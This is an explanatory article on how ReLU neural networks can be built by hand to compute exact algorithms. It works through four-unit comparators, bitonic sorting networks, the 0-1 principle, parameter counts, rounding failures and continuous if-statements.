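# Hand-constructed ReLU networks that compute exact algorithms such as sorting, and what they reveal about neural networks

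## What does it mean to set a network's weights by hand?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small calculations called *units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds another number called a *bias*, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Engineers normally set the weights and biases by training. A program starts with random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts every value slightly to reduce it. The finished network may perform very well, but nobody decided what any particular weight is for. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (Huybrechs, 2025) begins with the problem that mathematicians struggle to describe what a trained network represents, although they know more and more about what networks could represent in principle.

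Weights can also come from a specification, without any data. Someone who wants a network that returns its inputs in ascending order can work out on paper which weights produce that behaviour, and can give a reason for each one. The phrase "by hand" is slightly loose, because a short program may write the weights. Huybrechs's largest sorting network has 112 billion weights and biases, nearly all of them zero, and his code builds it in under ten minutes on a ten-year-old processor. He concedes that ordinary sorting programs are much faster, so nobody would use the network to sort anything, but it is interesting because its builder understands all of it.

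### Units, layers and a network for |x|

The nonlinear function throughout is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) credits ReLU to Fukushima in 1980 and to Nair and Hinton in 2010.

Units that read the same inputs and work side by side form a *layer*. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Their number is the network's depth, and the number of units in one of them is its width. The output layer only takes weighted sums, without a ReLU. Written as a formula, a network with k hidden layers is

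f = T₍ₖ₊₁₎ ∘ ReLU ∘ Tₖ ∘ … ∘ ReLU ∘ T₁,

where each T is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, and the circle means "apply the right-hand map first".

A network for the absolute value |x| needs one hidden layer of two units. The first unit has weight 1 and the second has weight −1, both biases are 0, and the output adds the two results, each with weight 1. In symbols, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = 3, the units' totals are 3 and −3, ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −2.5, the totals are −2.5 and 2.5, ReLU turns these into 0 and 2.5, and the output is 2.5. If the second output weight is changed from 1 to −1, the network returns x itself. For x = −2.5, it then computes 0 − 2.5 = −2.5. This lets a builder carry a value unchanged through a layer where ReLU would otherwise turn every negative number into 0.

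Huybrechs reads ReLU as an if-statement in program code that returns the total if it is at least zero and returns zero otherwise. Both branches return zero when the total is zero, so the output never jumps. Any if-statement written into a ReLU network must likewise have branches that agree wherever its condition switches.

### Which functions these networks compute

A function is *continuous piecewise linear* if it has no jumps and its input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, on each of which the function is affine. The absolute value, for example, equals −x to the left of zero and x to the right. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved that ReLU networks compute all such functions and no others.

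One half of the proof, that every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, is short. Each input determines which hidden units have a positive total. While that on/off pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always passes its total along or always outputs zero, so the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) shows that each pattern corresponds to a region defined by linear inequalities, where the network equals Wx + b for a matrix W and a vector b that depend only on the pattern. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so there are finitely many regions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by noting that a single unit is continuous and piecewise linear, and that adding or composing such functions yields another.

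The other half takes an actual construction. For one input, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a recipe with one ReLU per kink. Let the function have slopes m₁, m₂, …, mₙ from left to right, with kinks at x₂, …, xₙ, and let it pass through the point (x₁, y₁) on its first piece. Then

f(x) = y₁ + m₁(x − x₁) + (m₂ − m₁) ReLU(x − x₂) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) ReLU(x − xₙ).

Each term stays at zero until its kink, then changes the slope by the right amount. For example, suppose a ramp is 0 for negative x, climbs with slope 1 until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. Its slopes are 0, 1 and 0, so the recipe gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). At x = 0.4 this is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and at x = 3 it is 3 − 2 = 1. Arora and colleagues showed that the recipe uses close to the fewest units possible, because a network with one hidden layer needs at least p − 1 units and at most p to compute a function with p pieces.

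With several inputs the kinks are no longer points but lines, planes and their higher-dimensional relatives, and the recipe fails. Arora and colleagues rely instead on an earlier theorem of Wang and Sun, by which any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each with a plus or a minus sign, and each the maximum of at most n + 1 affine functions. It remains to build a maximum, and the network for |x| already contains the means:

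max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

Repeating this on pairs of numbers, then on pairs of the results, and so on, gives the maximum of n + 1 numbers in ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. (Arora and colleagues also count the output layer, so their depth is one higher.) The theorem limits the depth but not the number of units the network needs.

Sorting belongs to this class of functions. For three numbers with x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₁, the sorted list is (x₂, x₃, x₁). In the region where this ordering holds, the function only rearranges its inputs, so it is affine there. There are six such regions, one for each possible ordering, and neighbouring regions meet where two values tie. On the other side of x₂ = x₃, for example, the output is (x₃, x₂, x₁), which is the same list when x₂ and x₃ are equal. Sorting is therefore continuous, and by the theorem a ReLU network can sort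 exactly.

Some functions closely related to sorting fall outside the class. A function that returns 1 if a list is in order and 0 if not has to jump when two entries change order, and so does a function that returns the position of the largest entry. No ReLU network computes either of them exactly on all real inputs.

### A function, an algorithm and a network are different things

The theorem shows that a network for sorting exists, but it gives little help in building one. Sixteen numbers have about 21 trillion orderings, too many to handle region by region. Huybrechs sorts sixteen numbers with 320 hidden units by starting from a procedure for sorting instead of a description of the sorted result.

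A *function* fixes which output belongs to which input, an *algorithm* is a sequence of steps for getting from the input to the output, and a *network* is a particular set of weights. In *Homework 1* (2022), from a University of Toronto course on neural networks, students first choose weights for a small block that puts two numbers in order, then wire copies of the block together to sort four. Bubble Sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours, takes six blocks. Merge Sort, which sorts two halves and then merges them, takes five. An optional part drops the blocks and finds, say, the third-smallest number by counting how many entries lie below each one. All these methods give the same sorted list, so the answers alone don't show which one a student used.

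Choosing an algorithm does not determine the weights. For example, the absolute value of x equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but it also equals ½ ReLU(2x) + ⅓ ReLU(−3x), because multiplying a unit's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number leaves the result unchanged. Every hidden unit in a ReLU network can be rescaled this way, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function, many of them by essentially the same steps.

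### Exact is not approximate, and possible is not learned

A network computes a function exactly if its output equals the target for every allowed input. Much of the best-known theory concerns approximation, which is a weaker requirement. Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer and an S-shaped activation function can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and later results extended this to other activations. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) stresses that a single hidden layer always suffices for approximation if it is wide enough, so the question of how many layers a function requires only becomes interesting when the output must be exact.

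*Hand-coded neural networks* (Fisher, 2019) gives a three-unit ReLU network, written in a few lines of JavaScript, that approximates a test of whether two numbers are both positive. The network computes ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(−y)). If both numbers are positive the output is 1, and if either is below −1 the output is 0. But for x = −0.5 and y = 1 the output is 0.5, when it should be 0. Multiplying the two inner terms by 100 shrinks the region of intermediate outputs to a hundredth of its width. No finite weight removes that region, because the network's output changes continuously while the true test jumps from 0 to 1.

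The square x² is continuous but still fails, because it curves everywhere. Huybrechs approximates it on the interval from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 2⁻²ᴸ after L steps of a folding procedure, and by L = 26 the error is as small as the rounding error of standard double-precision arithmetic. On a real computer, an approximate network can therefore be as good as an exact one. An exact network can also give a wrong answer there. With x = 1 and y = −10²⁰, the exact formula for the maximum given above returns 0 in double precision instead of 1, because the computer keeps only about sixteen digits and the 1 is lost in the sums. "Exact" therefore means exact for ideal real numbers, without rounding. Exactness also depends on which inputs are allowed. The Toronto students, for example, may assume that their numbers are positive and distinct, which makes the two-number block easier to build.

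A hand construction proves that suitable weights exist, but whether training would find them is a largely separate question, according to Huybrechs. A well-known example is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it, because ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). According to the course text *Breaking Through*, people in 1969 could already design multi-layer networks for XOR by hand but had no broadly effective way to train one to find the solution.

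### From logic nets to programmed networks

Researchers designed networks' connections by hand before they trained them. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled a neuron as an all-or-none device that fires when enough of its incoming synapses are active, unless an inhibitory synapse blocks it. They proved that a matching net can be built for each of a broad class of logical expressions, and they presented their method as a way of building nets "to order". Their example net reproduces an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. Its "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. McCulloch and Pitts chose wiring,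 thresholds and numbers of synapses, not real-valued weights, but like later builders they started with a specification and built a net to meet it. Lippmann (1987) described a designed network much closer to sorting, which finds the largest of eight inputs with a binary tree of small comparison subnetworks.

Setting weights by hand later became a teaching exercise. The University of Toronto's *Homework 3* (2017) includes the problem of finding weights that make a network output 1 if four numbers are in strictly increasing order and 0 otherwise, and the University of Toronto's *Homework 1* (2019) repeats it. The units are hard thresholds, which output 1 if their total is at least 0 and 0 if not, so the network can make the jump between 0 and 1 that a ReLU network cannot. One solution has three hidden units whose totals are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₄, with all biases zero. Each hidden unit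 outputs 1 when its pair is out of order or tied. The output unit gives each of them the weight −1, so it outputs 1 only when all three output 0.

Huybrechs treats a network as a program that someone writes. Each layer does many operations in parallel, and successive layers act as successive calls of a function. He asks which algorithms a person can translate into weights, and he describes his sorting network as one "which we can completely understand".

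Hardly anyone could write that about a trained network, and a hand-built counterpart does not automatically help explain it. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out in 1943 that many different nets produce the same behaviour, so a record of behaviour, however long, does not identify the net that produced it. A trained network that sorts perfectly might follow Huybrechs's steps, or other steps, or nothing that a programmer would recognise as an algorithm. This leaves the question of what people can learn about trained networks from ones they understand completely.

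## How can a ReLU network sort a list exactly?

Huybrechs's sorting network consists of many copies of one small part, the *comparator*, which takes two numbers and returns the smaller first and the larger second. A few lines of algebra give weights that make four ReLU units act as a comparator. Arranging the comparators to sort every possible list is harder, so Huybrechs uses a design that Ken Batcher published in 1968 for computer hardware.

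### A comparator from four units

The obvious program for the larger of two numbers is an if-statement: if x ≥ y, return x, and otherwise return y. Huybrechs subtracts y from both branches. What remains is ReLU(x − y), and adding y back gives

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y.

The same steps for the smaller number give

min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x).

Both formulas contain a bare y, and the output layer cannot supply it, because it reads only the hidden units and not the inputs. Two more units therefore carry y through the hidden layer as ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), and both outputs use them. The comparator has four units in total, with the totals x − y, y − x, y and −y. As matrices, its weights are

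```
      ⎡  1  −1 ⎤
A  =  ⎢ −1   1 ⎥          B  =  ⎡ 0  −1   1  −1 ⎤
      ⎢  0   1 ⎥                ⎣ 1   0   1  −1 ⎦
      ⎣  0  −1 ⎦
```

Each row of A holds the input weights of one hidden unit. The first row of B combines the four units into the minimum, and the second row combines them into the maximum. All biases are zero.

For x = 7 and y = 3, the four totals are 4, −4, 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into 4, 0, 3 and 0. The first output is −0 + 3 − 0 = 3 and the second is 4 + 3 − 0 = 7. The comparator also works for negative numbers. For x = −1 and y = −4, the units output 3, 0, 0 and 4, and the results are −4 and 3 − 4 = −1. Swapping the two rows of B gives a comparator that returns the larger number first, without adding units or weights. A comparator based on the formula max(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|)/2 would also have four units, but 16 nonzero weights instead of 12.

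Three units are too few if x and y can be any real numbers. The two outputs have a kink only along the line x = y, so at least one unit must have its kink there. A unit whose kink lies elsewhere needs a partner that cancels the kink, and such a pair can only add multiples of one affine function, plus a constant, to the outputs. Suppose one unit has its kink on the line x = y and the other two form a cancelling pair. Where the first unit outputs zero, the pair would have to produce both x and y, which are not multiples of the same function. If two or three units have their kinks on the line, there is no cancelling pair, so the outputs could depend only on x − y and would be the same for (5, 5) as for (6, 6).

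If y is never negative, however, ReLU(−y) is always zero, so that unit can be left out. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021) describes a three-unit comparator for inputs between 0 and 1, with units that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(y − x). The first plus the third is the maximum, and the second minus the third is the minimum. The same saving works for any inputs with a known lower limit, since one bias can shift them above zero before sorting and another can shift them back afterwards.

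### Why fixed wiring suits a neural network

A *sorting network*, in the older, hardware sense of "network", is an arrangement of parallel wires and comparators that puts every possible input list in order. There is one wire for each entry of the list, and numbers travel along the wires from left to right. Each comparator connects two wires and sends the smaller number along one and the larger along the other. According to the textbook chapter *Sorting Networks*, Armstrong, Nelson and O'Connor first explored such arrangements in 1954.

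These diagrams are easy to turn into weights because the choice of which wires to compare does not depend on the data. The third comparator always joins the same two wires, regardless of the results of the first two. *Sorting Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Sauerwald (2015), contrasts this with serial algorithms such as quicksort, which do not fix their sequence of comparisons in advance. Quicksort picks one entry as a pivot, moves smaller entries in front of it and larger ones behind it, and then sorts the two groups separately. Its next comparisons therefore depend on which group each entry landed in. The weights of a trained or hand-built ReLU network, by contrast, stay the same for every input.

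Quicksort's intermediate lists also can't be represented exactly for all inputs by any layer of a ReLU network, because every unit computes a continuous function of the input and these lists can jump. Suppose quicksort takes the first entry as its pivot and keeps the others in their original order within each group. It then rearranges (5, 4.9, 1) into (4.9, 1, 5), but (5, 5.1, 1) into (1, 5, 5.1). As the middle entry passes 5, the first position of the half-sorted list jumps from about 5 to 1, even though the final sorted list changes continuously. A sorting network avoids this problem because every wire carries a minimum or a maximum of values on earlier wires, and these are continuous functions of the input.

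Comparators that touch different wires can work at the same time. A group of them forms a *stage*, and each stage becomes one hidden layer. Between stages, the signal passes through the output matrix B of one set of comparators and then the input matrix A of the next. There is no ReLU between them, so the builder can multiply the two matrices into a single weight matrix. The numbers on the wires are then computed only as part of the next layer's weighted sums, and no individual unit outputs them.

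If a list can contain any real numbers, a wire that no comparator uses in a given stage still needs two hidden units to carry its value through the ReLU. Two idle wires need four units, the same as a comparator, so with N wires each hidden layer has 2N units however many comparators it contains. For a given N, the total number of hidden units therefore depends only on the number of stages, and leaving a comparator out of a stage removes some weights but no units.

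### Testing zeros and ones is enough

According to the *0-1 principle*, a comparator network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones also correctly sorts every list of numbers. Checking a network for sixteen entries therefore requires testing only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists, instead of all 21 trillion orderings. The textbook chapter *Sorting Networks* credits the principle to W. G. Bouricius in 1954 and proves it.

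The first step uses a function f that never decreases, meaning that f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. Applying f to both inputs of a comparator either preserves their order or makes them equal, so the comparator outputs f(min(x, y)) and f(max(x, y)). Since this holds for each comparator in turn, applying f to every input of the whole arrangement has the same effect as applying f to every output.

Now suppose that an arrangement sorts all lists of zeros and ones but fails on some other list, where it places a larger number b ahead of a smaller number a. Let f turn every number up to a into 0 and every number above a into 1. Since f never decreases, the first step shows that if we apply f to the inputs, the arrangement outputs f(b) = 1 ahead of f(a) = 0. The arrangement therefore fails on a list of zeros and ones, which contradicts the assumption.

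The proof relies on the arrangement containing only comparators, and the principle fails for ReLU networks in general. For example, a network with two hidden units can output ReLU(x + y − 1) in the first position and ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) in the second. This network sorts all four pairs of zeros and ones correctly, but for x = 0.5 and y = 0.2 it returns 0 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. Testing a trained network on every list of zeros and ones therefore does not prove that it sorts other lists, unless the network is separately shown to be made of comparators. In a hand-built network, the formulas for min and max show this.

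### Merging lists that rise and then fall

Batcher's method, *bitonic sort*, is a version of merge sort. A *bitonic* list rises and then falls, like 1, 4, 6, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2, or falls and then rises. A list that only rises or only falls also counts. Joining an ascending list to a descending one gives a bitonic list, so a method that sorts bitonic lists can merge any two sorted lists.

The basic step splits the list into two halves and compares each entry in the first half with the entry in the same position in the second. In the example, this compares 1 with 7, 4 with 5, 6 with 3, and 8 with 2. The smaller number of each pair goes to the first half, which becomes 1, 4, 3, 2, and the larger goes to the second half, which becomes 7, 5, 6, 8. Every number in the first half is now smaller than every number in the second, and each half is bitonic. Repeating the step inside each half gives 1, 2,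 3, 4 and 6, 5, 7, 8. A final round on neighbouring pairs completes the sort.

We can see why this always works by writing a bitonic list of zeros and ones around a ring, with its last entry next to its first. The ones form a single unbroken block, and the step compares opposite positions. If at most half the entries are ones, no two ones are opposite each other, so every minimum is 0 and the first half becomes all zeros. The second half holds the maxima, and its ones form an unbroken block when it is written around its own ring. If more than half the entries are ones, every opposite pair contains at least one of them, so the second half becomes all ones and the zeros in the first half form an unbroken block on its ring. Either way, nothing in the first half exceeds anything in the second, and both halves are bitonic. The textbook chapter reaches the same result by drawing four cases. The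 result extends to bitonic lists of any numbers because the proof of the 0-1 principle turns entries into zeros and ones with a function that never decreases, and such a function keeps a bitonic list bitonic.

A bitonic list of 2ᵏ entries halves k times before only single entries remain, so merging takes k stages. To sort an arbitrary list, the method first sorts neighbouring pairs, alternately upward and downward, so that each group of four is bitonic. It then merges the groups of four, again in alternating directions, and continues with groups of eight, sixteen and so on. For a list of N = 2ᴸ entries, the stages add up to

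1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2.

### Four numbers, layer by layer

For four numbers, L = 2, so there are three stages and three hidden layers. In the first layer, one comparator puts positions 1 and 2 in ascending order and another puts positions 3 and 4 in descending order. The second layer compares positions 1 and 3, and positions 2 and 4. The third compares positions 1 and 2, and positions 3 and 4, and puts both pairs in ascending order. Each layer has two comparators, which use eight units in total. The table shows how the list (5, −1, 2, 7) changes as it passes through the network.

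| Hidden layer | Pairs compared | Outputs of the eight units | List on the wires afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, −1) up, (2, 7) down | 6, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 5, 7, 0 | −1, 5, 7, 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 7) up, (5, 2) up | 0, 8, 7, 0 and 3, 0, 2, 0 | −1, 2, 7, 5 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) up, (7, 5) up | 0, 3, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 5, 0 | −1, 2, 5, 7 |

After the first layer, the list rises from −1 to 7 and then falls to 2, so it is bitonic. After the second layer, the two smallest numbers are in the first half and the two largest are in the second.

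The weights of the second layer come from multiplying B and A. Call the outputs of the first layer u₁ to u₈. Position 1 holds a minimum, which is −u₂ + u₃ − u₄. Position 3 holds a maximum, because the second comparator sorts downward, and its value is u₅ + u₇ − u₈. The first unit of the second layer needs the difference between the two positions, so its total is

−u₂ + u₃ − u₄ − u₅ − u₇ + u₈.

For the list in the table, this is −0 + 0 − 1 − 0 − 7 + 0 = −1 − 7 = −8, which ReLU turns into 0. Someone who saw only these six weights of 1 and −1 might not guess that the unit compares two positions in a half-sorted list.

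The input matrix has 8 × 4 = 32 entries, the two matrices between hidden layers have 64 each, and the output matrix has 32, which makes 192 weights. There are also 28 biases, eight for each hidden layer and four for the output, so the network has 220 parameters. All the biases and half the weights are zero, which leaves 96 nonzero parameters. The input and output matrices each have twelve nonzero weights, six for each of the two comparators in a layer. In the matrices between hidden layers, each comparator has two units that compare positions, with six nonzero weights each, like the one above, and two that carry a value, with three each. That makes 18 for each comparator and 36 for each matrix, so the total is 12 + 36 + 36 + 12 = 96.

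### From four numbers to 16,384

The same construction works for any N = 2ᴸ. The network has L(L + 1)/2 hidden layers, each with N/2 comparators and therefore 2N units. Counting every entry of every matrix and every bias, it has

4N² + 3N + (L(L + 1)/2 − 1)(4N² + 2N)

parameters. The nonzero ones number

6N + 9N(L(L + 1)/2 − 1).

The first term covers the input and output matrices, and the second counts 9N weights for each matrix between hidden layers. Two formulas in Huybrechs's text differ from these. He once gives the number of layers as N(log N)²/2, which would be 128 for sixteen numbers, but his diagram for that case has ten layers. His formula for the nonzero parameters divides L(L + 1)/2 by 2 a second time. It would give 672 for sixteen numbers, but his table lists about 1,400, close to the corrected formula's 1,392. The formulas above reproduce all the parameter counts in his table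 up to rounding, so the slips do not affect his results.

| List length | Hidden layers | Units per layer | All parameters | Nonzero parameters | Time to sort one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 32 | 10 thousand | 1.4 thousand | 5.6 microseconds |
| 64 | 21 | 128 | 346 thousand | 11.9 thousand | 38.2 microseconds |
| 256 | 36 | 512 | 9.4 million | 82.2 thousand | 169 microseconds |
| 1,024 | 55 | 2,048 | 230 million | 504 thousand | 1.0 milliseconds |
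| 4,096 | 78 | 8,192 | 5.2 billion | 2.9 million | 5.5 milliseconds |
| 16,384 | 105 | 32,768 | 112 billion | 15.4 million | 30.1 milliseconds |

In the largest network, only about one parameter in 7,300 is nonzero. Storing the matrices in full at double precision would take about 900 gigabytes, and Huybrechs's computer had 16 gigabytes of memory, so he stores only the nonzero parameters. The running time also depends on these, at about two nanoseconds each for lists of 256 entries or more. When the list grows from 4,096 to 16,384 entries, the running time grows about 5.5-fold and the number of nonzero parameters 5.4-fold, whereas the full parameter count grows more than 21-fold.

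The construction can also be adapted to lists whose length is not a power of two. The textbook chapter *Sorting Networks* describes a variant in which every comparator sends the larger number to the lower wire. To sort three numbers, a builder can take the four-number version of this variant and imagine that the bottom wire carries a number larger than the others. That number would never move, so the builder can delete its wire and every comparator attached to it. The remaining comparators sort any three numbers by comparing wires 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again.

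### In what sense is the network optimal?

Huybrechs claims that his sorting network has optimal computational complexity "in a sense" when the list is long. One way to judge this is to count comparisons. A list of N different numbers has N! possible orderings, where N! means 1 × 2 × … × N, and any method that sorts by comparing entries must distinguish all of them. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so c comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᶜ orderings. The method therefore needs at least log₂(N!) comparisons in the worst case, which is roughly N log₂ N for a long list.

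Bitonic sort uses N/2 comparators in each of L(L + 1)/2 stages, or N × L(L + 1)/4 in total. This is (L + 1)/4 times N log₂ N, a factor that grows with the length of the list. For 16,384 numbers, the network contains 860,160 comparators, and the lower bound is about 206,000. By this standard the network is close to optimal for any list someone would actually sort, but not as the list grows without limit, which is the case his claim is about. The claim is weaker still if zeros count as parameters, because the full matrices grow faster than N². It is easier to defend if only nonzero weights count, since their number grows like N(log N)², one logarithmic factor above the bound.

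In 1983, Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi found a sorting network that reaches the bound, up to a constant factor. Its number of stages grows in proportion to log N, and its number of comparators in proportion to N log N. No sorting network can grow more slowly, because each entry must be able to reach every position, which takes at least log₂ N stages. Kahale and colleagues later raised this lower limit to about 3.27 log₂ N for long lists, according to *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks*. But the textbook chapter gives the constant factors in the 1983 network's growth rates as many thousands and describes the network as unusable in practice. Even if it needed only 1,000 log₂ N stages, it would have fewer stages than bitonic sort only for lists of 2²⁰⁰⁰ entries or more, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The web page *Bitonic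 sort* likewise describes the 1983 network as slower at every practical size.

Bitonic sort is not always the best choice, even for short lists. For sixteen numbers, the shallowest sorting network has nine stages, one fewer than the bitonic network, and would save a hidden layer of 32 units. Four numbers need only five comparators instead of six. Black's entry *bitonic sort*, in an online dictionary of algorithms, lists a five-comparator sequence that compares the neighbouring pairs first, then positions 1 and 3 and positions 2 and 4, and finally only the middle two. This sequence still takes three stages, and its ReLU version would have the same 24 hidden units as the bitonic one, because the last layer would have to carry the two outer values through the ReLU unchanged.

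Bubble sort fits into 2N − 3 stages, because comparisons that involve different wires can share a stage. Huybrechs, who contrasts it with bitonic sort, says it would need a number of layers proportional to N², but only the number of comparators grows that fast. *Odd-even transposition sort*, a web page, describes a related method that needs N stages and N(N − 1)/2 comparators. Each stage compares neighbours, starting alternately from an odd and an even position. For 16,384 numbers, this method would still need 16,384 hidden layers, compared with 105 for bitonic sort, and about 134 million comparators, compared with 860,160.

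All these lower bounds apply only to networks built from comparators. A ReLU unit can add and scale its inputs as well as compare them, so the bounds don't rule out a different design that sorts with, say, two hidden layers.

### Earlier exact constructions

Huybrechs writes that the neural networks in earlier literature sort only approximately, which is true of the work he discusses but not of all earlier work. The work he discusses was aimed at training. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022), for example, makes the sorting step differentiable so that errors can be passed back through it. Siegel (2024), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that a ReLU network with L(L + 1)/2 hidden layers sorts N = 2ᴸ numbers exactly. His proof also starts from a four-unit comparator and arranges copies of it by bitonic sort. He allows a width of up to 4N, but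 N/2 comparators with four units each need only 2N, the width that Huybrechs states.

Siegel used the sorting network in a proof, to control the error when ReLU networks approximate smooth functions. He read only one position of the sorted list, which gives a network that returns the k-th largest input. He mentions that the depth could be reduced to a constant times log N, though the constant is very large, and he did not need that version. He proves that the network exists and gives an upper bound on its size. Huybrechs adds explicit matrices, exact parameter counts, working code and measured running times.

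The 2021 paper with the three-unit comparator also turned sorting networks into ReLU networks, for inputs between 0 and 1. It gives each stage two hidden layers, one to compare values and one to hold the results, and uses 72 weights to sort three numbers. The second layer is unnecessary because its units only pass on values that are never negative, so removing it and multiplying the weight matrices on either side gives the same outputs. This leaves three hidden layers of four units each, with 12 + 16 + 16 + 12 = 56 weights. The smaller network is a counterexample to the paper's suggestion, based on its experiments, that its networks were about as small as possible.

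### Where rounding breaks exactness

Rounding affects the comparator just as it affects the earlier formula for the maximum. Let x = 1 and y = 33,554,432, which is 2²⁵. Standard 32-bit numbers, the most common format for neural networks according to the 2021 paper, keep only 24 significant binary digits. Both inputs fit into this format, but their difference, 33,554,431, needs 25 digits, and the computer rounds it up to 33,554,432. The minimum then comes out as

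−33,554,432 + 33,554,432 − 0 = 0

instead of 1. The maximum is still correct. The output is therefore in ascending order, and a test that checked only the order would pass it, but one of the original numbers has disappeared and a 0 has taken its place.

If the same two numbers arrive in the opposite order, the comparator correctly returns 1 and 33,554,432. The second unit then outputs 0, and the minimum comes directly from the units that carry y = 1. The network can therefore lose a small number or keep it depending on its position in the list. In double precision, the same problem occurs with larger numbers. For example, the comparator can still return 0 for the minimum of 1 and 2⁵⁴.

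An ordinary sorting program introduces no rounding error, because it compares two stored numbers and moves them without changing either. A ReLU comparator has to compute the smaller number by subtracting a difference from the larger one, so it loses any digits that were rounded off in the difference. With whole numbers, the network remains exact in 32-bit arithmetic as long as every intermediate sum stays within 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Each unit in the bitonic network adds at most six terms, so if all entries are whole numbers between minus one million and one million, no partial sum exceeds six million in magnitude and the network sorts the list exactly.

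## Which algorithms can be written into a ReLU network, and which cannot?

Before turning a program into weights, a builder has to check it for jumps (discontinuities). A jump can occur in the final output, such as the position of the largest entry, or in an intermediate value, as in quicksort.

### Values are available, positions are not

A ReLU network cannot give the exact position of the largest entry for every list, because its output is continuous and the position jumps. In the list (t, 1 − t), for example, the largest entry moves from position 2 to position 1 as t rises past 0.5. The network's outputs just before and just after t = 0.5 must be nearly equal, so at least one of them is wrong by about 0.5 or more, whatever rule we choose for ties.

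The same list rules out two other tasks. The answer to "is this list in ascending order?" changes from yes to no at the crossing. The sorting permutation, which gives the original position of each entry in the sorted list, changes from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The sorted values do not jump, so Siegel's network can return the k-th largest value, but no ReLU network can return that value's original position for all real inputs. Nor can one return a value attached to the selected entry, such as the price at the nearest of several shops, because that price jumps when another shop becomes the nearest.

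Units with a hard threshold, which output only 0 or 1, have the opposite limitation. *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (2021) proves that two hidden layers of such units can compute any function that is constant on each of finitely many flat-sided regions. These functions include the sorting permutation and the yes/no answer. But a network with h threshold units in its last hidden layer has at most 2ʰ different outputs, so it cannot return even the smaller of two arbitrary real numbers.

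### If-statements whose branches meet

Huybrechs works out when a ReLU network can compute "if a(x) ≥ 0 then b(x), else c(x)", given that earlier layers have computed a, b and c from the input x. He assumes that x is a single number from a bounded interval and that a(x) changes sign only once, at x\*. Because the network's output is continuous in x, b(x\*) must equal c(x\*).

A unit that reads only a(x) outputs a(x) or zero, and never b(x), so the builder needs a way to switch each branch off on one side of x\*. Huybrechs first measures both branches from their common value, with

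b̂(x) = b(x) − b(x\*) and ĉ(x) = c(x) − c(x\*).

If b̂ happens to be positive where a is positive and negative where a is negative, ReLU(b̂) switches it off on the correct side. But b̂ may have the same sign on both sides. For that case he makes a *crossing assumption*: there are constants β > 0 and γ > 0 such that βa − b̂ and γa − ĉ both change sign at x\*. Suppose that both are positive where a is positive and negative where a is negative. The statement's result is then

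z = b(x\*) + β ReLU(a) − ReLU(βa − b̂) + ReLU(ĉ − γa) − γ ReLU(−a).

Huybrechs prints b(0) instead of b(x\*), which is correct only if the switch is at zero. Where a is positive, the last two terms are zero and the rest sum to b(x\*) + βa − (βa − b̂) = b(x). Where a is negative, the second and third terms are zero and the rest sum to b(x\*) + ĉ − γa + γa = c(x).

For a numerical check, let a(x) = x − 2, b(x) = 4 − |x − 2| and c(x) = 4 + 2|x − 2|. Both branches equal 4 at x = 2, and neither b̂ nor ĉ changes sign there. The constants β = 2 and γ = 3 satisfy the assumption. At x = 5 we have a = 3, b̂ = −3 and ĉ = 6, so

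z = 4 + 2 × 3 − ReLU(6 + 3) + ReLU(6 − 9) − 0 = 4 + 6 − 9 = 1,

which is b(5). At x = 1 we have a = −1, b̂ = −1 and ĉ = 2, so

z = 4 + 0 − ReLU(−2 + 1) + ReLU(2 + 3) − 3 × 1 = 4 + 5 − 3 = 6,

which is c(1).

If the branches disagree at x\*, the formula still gives a continuous function, but not the one in the program. For example, with branches 1 and 0, it returns 1 everywhere.

Huybrechs considers the crossing assumption mild and writes that bounded slopes are enough to satisfy it. This is not quite true in general. If a(x) = x³ and b̂(x) = |x|, then βa − b̂ is negative just to either side of zero for every β. Inside a ReLU network, however, a is piecewise linear and has a nonzero slope where it leaves zero, so any large enough β and γ work. The builder still has to know the three functions well enough to choose β and γ.

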